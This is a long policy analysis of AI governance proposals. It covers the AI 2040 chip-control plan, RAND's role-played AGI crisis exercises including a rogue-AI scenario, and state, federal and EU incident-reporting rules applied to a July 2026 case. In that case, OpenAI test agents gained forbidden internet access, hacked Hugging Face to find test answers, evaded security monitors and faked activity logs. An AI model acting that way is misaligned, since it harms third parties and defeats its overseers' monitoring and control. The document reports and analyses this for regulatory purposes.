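Davidson would rather begin the other way round, by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting software improve slowly. A cheater would then have less computing power to seize, and the two countries could add chips later. Starting with chips is harder to reverse, because nobody will want to demolish factories worth trillions. But better software is much easier for a hidden project to steal than better hardware and, at a given level of ability, may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. One reader added that software progress is harder to predict, and that two governments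 would struggle to agree on which research to allow. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. In the table above, his alternative would push the Chinese project towards the upper rows unless the two countries kept their algorithms secret.

### Cheating that only slows America

A covert project could be worth starting for China even if it never produced a superintelligence. China begins the scenario well behind the US, so anything that holds the US back for a few years helps China. A Chinese leader might accept a small chance of success if the attempt also tied up American inspectors and delayed American companies.

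But most of this benefit comes from the deal itself. If China complies, it gets a long American slowdown, access to American algorithms and a larger share of the world's chips. If it cheats and the US finds out, the race resumes with the US far ahead. So if China mainly wants to slow the US, it has good reason to keep the deal in place, at least until it has caught up.

Small violations are harder to prevent. One reader argued that states rarely make the dramatic moves that deterrence is designed for and usually prefer interference they can deny. Suppose Chinese officials delay a few inspections, object to every algorithm that would suit American hardware and run some declared chips slightly above the ceiling. None of this would justify destroying the data centres in Canada, and China knows it. A milder penalty would be more believable. For example, the US could stop sending the "continue"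 message to a tenth of China's chips until the inspections resumed.

Davidson thinks the US should also worry about a China that keeps its promises for years. If the deal then broke down and nobody carried out the threat, China would be much closer to the US than it is today, and its industrial strength could let it win the race. He fears this would lead to a single global dictator, though he believes the plan reduces the danger from AI itself by more than it increases the danger of dictatorship. Some of the critics quoted by Mowshowitz instead expect China to reject any deal that keeps it behind the US, and the US to reject any deal that lets China catch up.

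### Telling hope from forecast

In his essay *Selective Optimism*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan before publication, criticised how it was presented. He described *AI 2040* as an optimistic forecast and said readers can't easily tell which events it recommends and which it includes for realism. Many other readers reported the same difficulty.

Thomas Larsen, a co-author, replied by pointing to a supplement that sorts the events into the two kinds. Mowshowitz added that any story has to follow one path, and that the alternative is to have no scenario. He also rejected Ngo's suggestion to remove the dates, because critics would then complain about the lack of dates.

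The supplement explains the thinking behind Plan A, but Ngo's complaint still matters for the test of secret cheating. The wise American president is an assumption of the scenario, so it shouldn't count as evidence. China's agreement is supposed to follow from its interests, and a critic can dispute whether it does. The slow spread of useful algorithms is harder to classify because it depends partly on good American regulation, which is also assumed, and partly on a technical forecast about which algorithms work on a small number of chips. If that forecast is wrong, even a perfect American government can't keep the hidden project more than a decade behind.

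*Additional research for Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published the day after it released the plan, lists areas where the group wanted more work on whether the plan was feasible or even desirable.

### Alignment research that reaches the wrong answer

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but he doubts the plan would work. He expects people who study alignment with the help of AI systems to settle on wrong answers. He thinks honest research would probably show that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods. He expects that governments that had spent a decade preparing for it would find this hard to accept and would likely go ahead anyway.

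Even if the inspectors found every chip and both governments kept every promise, the two countries could still hand power to an AI that only seemed trustworthy. Cheating makes this more likely, because a government that suspects its rival of hiding a project is less willing to wait when researchers ask for five more years.

Soares still thinks the attempt could do some good, because it might produce evidence that convinces leaders to shut AI development down completely. The authors also describe a shutdown, which they call Plan S, and are sympathetic to it. They chose Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse eventually and the race to resume.

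One reader proposed destroying chips and chip factories to make the shutdown last, which Scher and colleagues had decided against. The reader estimated that countries would then need ten to twenty years to return to advanced AI. One of the authors said this might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a danger in hidden chips. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips gains little because everyone else has far more computing power. In a world without advanced computers, the same project could give its owner the only superintelligence. The reader answered that such a project would have no robot factories or drone armies to take over, and would have to build them where others could see.

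### Chip control and surveillance

The technologist Ramez Naam listed the plan's restrictions and concluded that they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches. He accepts that the authors want to prevent authoritarian rule, but thinks their proposals would bring it about. He wants power spread among private actors and governments, with outside audits of AI companies.

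Mowshowitz replied that free countries have accepted many intrusive rules, such as tax reporting and Covid-19 restrictions, without becoming dictatorships. He also thought Naam was comparing the plan with a future in which AI develops at full speed and nothing goes badly wrong. Naam said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control of AI. Naam's disagreement with Plan A is less about surveillance than about whether superintelligence is coming.

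Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure which of them is right. He prefers the threat to destroy computing capacity to some other ways of controlling AI, because a government that uses it loses its own data centres too. A government that could switch off only its enemies' chips would be much more tempted to do it. He suggests that the two camps agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

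In the early years, the controls would apply mainly to chip makers and the owners of large data centres. Like the treaty's limits, they would have to cover much smaller computers as chips and algorithms improved. Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten that stopping these improvements entirely could require measures that look authoritarian. He would rather finish the alignment research before a university's computers can train a dangerous AI. If the research ran late, the two governments would have to choose between watching far more people and letting small projects go undetected.

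## US government responses tested in a role-played AGI crisis

The AI Futures Project wrote every decision in *AI 2040* and assumed an American president who always chose well. In a tabletop exercise, other people make the decisions. They learn that a crisis has begun and have to recommend a response before time runs out. They don't know what will happen next, and they may disagree about what has already happened. In some exercises, a second team plays the adversary and tries to defeat the first team's decisions. A participant who has worked in government may point out that a department lacks the legal power to do what the scenario requires.

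RAND runs a series of role-playing exercises about AGI crises. Participants mostly advise a fictional president using the plans and powers the US government already has, so the exercises test existing policy more than any new rule.

### The "Day After" format

RAND used "Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before adapting them to cyberattacks in the 1990s. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes the cyberattack version, in which senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through a conflict between the US and Iran.

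The AGI version is short and simple enough to repeat often. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), one of several RAND reports on the series with that title, describes a two-hour session for 10 to 16 people who need no preparation. In many sessions they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set in the near future, and the group discusses what to recommend. A second briefing then usually describes how the crisis has worsened. Participants represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate the person who holds it. Notetakers record which judgments most influenced the discussion and which capabilities and plans the group lacked.

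Smith and colleagues chose this format because they doubt that the government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They think American policy is more likely to develop through crises, so they want officials to prepare for some of them. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. The total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

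### Two claims about AGI

In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American AI company passes a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI and asks the government for direct support. RAND ran the scenario six times, with experienced policymakers among the players.

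The participants had to decide how much to believe each claim. The Chinese deadline was only an ambition, and the American company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants also debated what was holding American companies back. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to build its own understanding of frontier AI and to agree on a framework for working with the companies before the technology became more powerful.

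The participants, who were advising the same president, split over China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Dodge and Hochberg disagree with Scher and colleagues in much the same way.

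Some options would have helped American companies but made a confrontation with China more likely. How seriously participants took these options depended on how much of an advantage they expected from being first. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether that advantage would last. They had about two hours to consider this issue, which is similar to Gwern's question about what the US would do with a one-year lead.

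### How a definition sets the deadline

Predd and colleagues found that recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues mention that some common definitions require AGI to do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, while others emphasise an AI's ability to become superhuman rapidly.

Suppose two members of the committee consider the company's request. One uses the human-level definition and thinks the company now has something like a large new workforce. She thinks it would be unfortunate if China had the same a year later, but that there is time to test the company's claim and ask Congress for money. Her colleague expects the system to improve itself far beyond human ability within weeks. He thinks waiting for Congress amounts to refusing the request, so he wants to release the money,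 waive the energy rules and open the classified data immediately.

Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required "short-circuiting the U.S. government's traditional processes". This is worrying because those processes are also how the government would discover that a company's claim was false. A company that wants support has a strong incentive to encourage the definition with the shortest deadline. But if the claim is true, a review lasting several months could be just as harmful. A team of government experts who could test the system within days would reduce both dangers, which is probably why participants cared so much about verifying technical claims.

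Another approach is for a government to tie its plans to particular AI abilities, such as breaking into power stations, rather than to AGI. It could then avoid arguing about the definition of AGI during a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised a January meeting where experts and policymakers, including two members of Congress, broadly agreed that the risks don't depend on a single milestone.

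In Viral Uplift, a later RAND scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. Their recommendations again depended partly on how they saw the technology, in this case on whether they thought AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely. They also depended on whether participants thought it better to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. The capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful on either view.

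### Missing plans and powers

The gaps in the government's plans were easiest to see in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario. In it, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

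Before they knew this, participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and try to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had attacked, they would need China's help to lock down networks before it spread. A committee that wrongly blamed China could therefore spend the first week mobilising against it, then need its help in the second week.

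Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, which makes them robust in the British workshop's terms. Participants wanted to protect critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be infected, and prepare to disable dangerous robots.

The US government would have struggled to carry out these responses. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government had little ability to do so. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to unplug first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own most of the systems involved and would have to cooperate, and some of the machines come from foreign manufacturers. The government would also depend on network owners for information about what the AI was doing. One group realised the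 AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise a response.

Every group also wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI to be set up before a crisis. Setting one up would be much harder during the week when each government suspected the other of the attack. A back channel is far less ambitious than a treaty or Plan A, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar as an early step.

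RAND's European branch later ran a related exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals carry out cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government has funded and promoted. The cabinet can pressure the developer, but this means admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion. The cabinet also has to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous the model is.

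Then a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helps, because the criminals can switch to the competitor's model. This is the closest that RAND's exercises come to testing a particular rule, and the rule fails for the same reason as the hypothetical identity checks on chip rentals.

The European officials also lost time arguing about whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They had no recent review of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't tell what to protect first. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use funding and procurement contracts to get more information from developers. A government could do this before any attack, but it would have no such influence over a foreign company that gives its model away.

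### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, a year before RAND published its European results, the Canadian government and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, co-hosted a one-day workshop in Ottawa that covered a wider range of futures. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, represented the government. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

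In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five possible rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. They selected five of the 30 resulting combinations for their scenarios, all set in 2030.

| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than today, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
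| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

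None of the five Ottawa scenarios ends with AGI, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect superintelligence to follow it almost immediately. Participants in Two Moonshots disagreed about how much time AGI would leave them, whereas the Ottawa organisers largely settled this by choosing the scenarios. They also deliberately favoured extreme futures because they think governments neglect such possibilities. Given these choices, it is unsurprising that the report recommends preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

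Comparing the scenarios revealed a conflict that testing only one could easily miss. In the first scenario, governments should encourage people to adopt AI. In the second, too much adoption could make critical systems fragile and push people out of important decisions, but a country that limits adoption on its own falls behind its rivals. Promoting AI everywhere would therefore work well in the first scenario but badly in the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend identifying areas where governments may need to limit AI, such as nuclear missile launches.

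The format probably affected the recommendations too. The Ottawa group could consider treaties and limits on development because the disaster was still years away. RAND's players joined after the disaster had started, so they asked for shutdown plans and telephone lines.

It is hard to know how much support each Canadian recommendation had, because the published report doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views and the Chatham House Rule bars anyone from revealing who said what. Readers therefore can't tell whether a proposal came from an intelligence official or an AI company.

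### What repeated runs can show

An exercise with a dozen people can go the way of its most persuasive participant, so RAND repeats each scenario with different groups. The four groups for Robot Insurgency were very unlike one another:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
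| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Nine of the twelve people in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government. Both groups asked for a back channel to China, so the request doesn't seem to depend on one profession or one forceful speaker.

Four runs are still very few. If 70% of all possible groups would make a certain request, four groups in a row would make it 24% of the time, and an observer might wrongly conclude that every group would. With ten runs, as in Viral Uplift, all ten groups would make the request only 3% of the time.

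Repeating the exercise doesn't correct a bias that all the groups share. Every group asked for a faster way to identify the attacker, but the scenario begins by hiding the attacker's identity. RAND's notetakers were looking for missing capabilities and plans, including ones that participants only implied, so the reports were almost certain to list some. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the groups didn't all face exactly the same crisis.

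The facilitator's questions also affect which concerns a group raises. In two runs, the group considered what the government could have done before the attack. When these groups discussed building shutdown switches into large numbers of products, they raised concerns about security and civil rights. A group that considers only the emergency could easily overlook these concerns.

Real officials might also behave differently. A former deputy secretary can probably portray a committee meeting realistically, but a junior analyst playing the Secretary of State has less experience to draw on. No player risks losing a job or having a real president reject their advice. Officials in an actual crisis would have large staffs to answer their questions, so a two-hour session may exaggerate how little the government would know. It may also understate how badly people reason when exhausted and frightened.

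A more basic limitation is that RAND writes the scenario for both turns beforehand. If participants in Two Moonshots offer China a deal, there is no Chinese team to accept it, reject it or cheat. The exercise can show which response a group prefers, but not whether it would work.

Smith and colleagues plan to give some future groups capabilities that earlier ones lacked, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. RAND could compare groups with and without each capability to see whether it changes what people recommend. RAND would also need someone to play the other side to learn whether the capability changes the outcome.

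The most reliable findings are those that people can check outside the role-play. For example, a phone call to the right department might show whether the government has a plan for disabling infected robots. Claims about what an American president would do in the crisis are much less reliable, even if many groups agree on them.

### Effects on policy

There is little evidence that exercises like these have changed AI policy. The closest case is the US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, in which executives from 14 technology companies joined officers to discuss a hypothetical crisis. It was set in the Pacific in 2027, with an adversary using AI to attack military networks faster than people could defend them. Each executive suggested a response and then took questions.

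Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that, as a result of the exercise, the Army planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested in it and test them in two cyber defence units. The Army also began work on a "risk continuum", a policy on how much freedom to give AI agents as a threat becomes more serious. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said he had written down 19 lessons, none of which was a product.

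The Army might have bought similar tools without the exercise, because it had already set aside the money and the executives came from an industry that sells such tools. The risk continuum is more likely to have come from the exercise, since Eubank said the need for one was among the biggest things he had learned. But when he spoke to reporters, his staff were still working out when an AI agent should be allowed to act without a human.

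## OpenAI's proposed federal rules tested against the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published a plan for federal AI rules on 2 June 2026. On 11 July, AI agents that it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The plan can therefore be tested against a real crisis. RAND had to invent its crises, and a sceptic can always say that an invented crisis would never happen. Neither OpenAI nor its critics could have picked the attack to get the result they wanted.

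### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a short blueprint for federal legislation. It proposes that Congress build on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and override state laws on the same risks. Developers would have to test their models for severe risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, publish their safety practices, hire an outside auditor every year and protect unreleased weights from theft. They would also have to report "critical safety incidents involving deployed models". The law would protect employees from retaliation for raising safety concerns.

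The blueprint gives a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting. Organisations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess the leading developers, including the powerful systems they use only in-house and how they monitor those systems.

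Two weeks later, Khan (2026) went through the plan clause by clause in a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan's main worry was that Congress could override the state laws immediately, freeing developers from those rules before the federal ones worked. The federal evaluations and audits depend on test methods and qualified auditors that don't exist yet and would take years to develop. Khan also pointed out that the deadline rule makes the CAISI evaluation weakest when CAISI is busiest.

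On incident reporting, Khan thought Congress would need to add a definition of a reportable incident, a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. Agreeing on the definition could take a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition.

### What happened in July

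OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in public products to measure the models' full ability. The agents gained open internet access, which they were not supposed to have, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

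Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had by then reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI confirmed this to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the attack.

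OpenAI's technical report in August added two earlier dates to the timeline, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. These dates are at least as useful for testing a rule as the date of the attack, because OpenAI could still have prevented the attack then.

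### The blueprint applied to the attack

Suppose Congress had passed the blueprint early enough for all of it to be working by the summer, with CAISI fully staffed. That is generous, given Khan's doubts about how long the work would take.

CAISI would have had no reason to examine the prototype before the test, because OpenAI wasn't going to release it. The blueprint would have required OpenAI to test whether its models were dangerously good at hacking, and the models attacked Hugging Face during just such a test. So the blueprint requires a risky test without setting any standard for containing the models during it. Its rule on protecting weights covers theft of the model but not what the model does while it runs.

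The periodic assessments would have had the best chance of preventing the attack. An assessor who visited OpenAI in June and asked how staff handle alerts might have heard about the May incident. But the blueprint doesn't specify how often assessors would visit. They would send their findings to CAISI, which would use them to advise policymakers but could not order a company to stop a test.

So only OpenAI could have halted the test on 27 June. The blueprint protects people who report safety failures, so an employee who disagreed with the decision to continue could have told a regulator, but the regulator would have had to persuade OpenAI to stop.

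Under the blueprint, OpenAI's duty to report the attack would have depended on whether a deployed model took part. The prototype clearly wasn't deployed. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case, because OpenAI described only the prototype as pre-release. A regulator could argue that Sol was a deployed model. OpenAI could reply that the version under test, which refused fewer requests and had no outside users, was not the one it had deployed. If the regulator won, OpenAI would have had to report the attack, but the blueprint doesn't set a deadline, name anyone to receive the report, or require the developer to tell the victim.

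Khan's commentary, written three weeks before the attack, had already identified the missing deadline and recipient. It also pointed out that developers can't observe incidents involving models whose weights they have published. But its discussion of incident reporting doesn't consider an attack during a company's own tests, the problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Khan had read the clause carefully, so this omission is a good reason to test proposals against events as well as read them closely.

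### The laws already passed

OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the state laws, so a sympathetic reader could assume that a federal law would keep their deadlines and their coverage of internal use. Whether this helps depends on how the state laws would have applied to the attack. The table compares the reporting duties in the state laws, the blueprint and EU law.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Do incident reports cover internal tests? | Deadline | Recipient |
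|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | No, only a proposal | Apparently not | None given | None given |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | Yes | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, from January 2027 | Yes | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
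| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably not before the model is on the market | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office |

The three state deadlines shorten to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 five days before the attack, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

All three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

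- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause doesn't require any harm, but the deception must happen outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

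KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the law excludes a test only if its purpose was to produce the behaviour in question.

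When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew if the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. There is now stronger evidence that they did. An independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they also faked parts of their activity logs.

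The last condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena think an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is too far from a mass-casualty disaster to meet it. An attorney general could answer that the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as two ways a model might cause a catastrophe, and that the agents had just done both on a smaller scale. A judge could accept either argument, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it had no duty to report.

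This uncertainty is a flaw in the definition. A developer has to decide whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe before reporting it, but investigators often need the report to find that out. Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or reveal a security failure.

A 2025 New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act had a broader clause. It counted a frontier model acting on its own, in ways no user had requested, as a safety incident if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed the level of risk, but nobody would have had to prove deception. The state later replaced this text to align the law with California's. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the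 attack.

The blueprint's list of incidents improves on the state laws' list by including "dangerous model behavior" even when no one is hurt. However, the blueprint apparently covers only deployed models. The state laws cover internal models but require harm or deception. A federal law that combined the blueprint's list of behaviours with the states' coverage of internal models would have required OpenAI to report the attack.

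### How soon the government would have known

If the state definition did cover the attack and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, SB 53 would have given it until 4 August to report. The RAISE Act and SB 315, which count from when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, would have given it until 23 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

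The mandatory report might also have contained less than the announcement. On California's form, the developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and states whether the incident involved internal use. The form has no question about how long the developer took to notice or whether there were earlier warnings.

OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the 27 June alert to anyone, because it was even less likely than the attack to meet the states' definition. If the alert had started the reporting deadlines, the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the attack, giving both states a warning in time to ask questions. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after the attack began, so its warning might have come too late.

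Hugging Face wouldn't have heard any sooner under these rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't mention victims, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that rule puts the duty on the victim, and Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it.

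OpenAI made its announcement after Hugging Face had gone public, when others were already trying to identify the attacker. A duty to report matters more when the victim never notices and the developer would rather keep quiet. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Nobody outside the industry can tell how many similar cases remain secret.

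### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine companies for breaking them until August 2026. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

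The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a provider places a model on the market, and that the prototype OpenAI says was mainly responsible for the attack was never released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that this model's involvement was enough for the duty to apply.

The Commission would then have to show that the attack was a serious incident, but the Act's definition fits models poorly. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI system is a working product, such as a hospital tool that reads X-rays, and a model is one component of it. The definition works well when the tool misses a tumour and a patient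 dies. Model developers face other risks, such as thieves copying the weights or a model misbehaving in the laboratory, which can occur before anyone has built a product or suffered harm.

The agents in July were arguably a system because they combined models with software that let them act. The Commission would still need to show serious harm. Hugging Face isn't obviously critical infrastructure, so the remaining basis would be damage to its property. DLA Piper considers many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

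Official guidance hasn't settled the question. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incident reporting covered high-risk AI systems and explicitly left out the Article 55 duty. The Commission published a reporting form for general-purpose models that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form makes reporting easier but can't change the definition in the Act. The Commission's power to make a company restrict or withdraw a model wouldn't have stopped the test either, because it applies to models on the market.

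### What would have prevented the attack

Most of these rules would only have required a report. The main exception is SB 53's requirement that large developers write and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. A strict framework could have obliged OpenAI to stop the test in May. But each company writes its own framework, and the duty concerns catastrophic risks, which OpenAI's staff may not have thought they were facing.

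Large developers must also send California a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules reward companies for looking less closely for risks unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessments.

Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. A monitor that only raises an alarm can run during a hacking test without affecting the score. But a monitoring tool did raise an alarm on 27 June, and the staff let the test continue, so a rule would also have to specify when a test must stop.

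For example, a law could require developers to stop a test whenever a model gains internet access without permission, tell a regulator within 72 hours and fix the fault before restarting. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to stop in late May, and the attack in July would have been much less likely. The rule would also interrupt tests over harmless faults and slow research that helps companies understand what their models can do. Some companies might respond by monitoring less. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping the first notice simple, with details to follow, and protecting confidential information so that companies have less reason to avoid reporting.

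A government power to block releases wouldn't have been enough, because nobody was going to deploy the prototype. Khan contrasts OpenAI's blueprint with a proposal Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests, a much stronger power than CAISI's advisory role.

The attack was also far from the worst case. If the agents had instead broken into a hospital's network and a patient had died, any report under these rules would have come after the death. The state laws would have required one because a loss of control had caused a death. The EU definition would also have fit better, though OpenAI could still have argued that the prototype was not on the market. The blueprint's limit to deployed models would still have been a problem.

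### OpenAI's later position

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to improve security throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. The request addresses the gap in OpenAI's June blueprint much more directly than the blueprint does, but it leaves open who would have to stop a test.

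Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI says its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. California could avoid much of the problem by applying the monitoring rule only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as it already does with the safety frameworks.

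California's legislature would have to make the change. SB 53 requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but not of what counts as a critical safety incident. New York has more flexibility. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, and that fines for failing to report start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

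State attorneys general acted under existing law. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. Investigators can use these powers to ask about the warnings in May and June, which California's incident form would not have covered.

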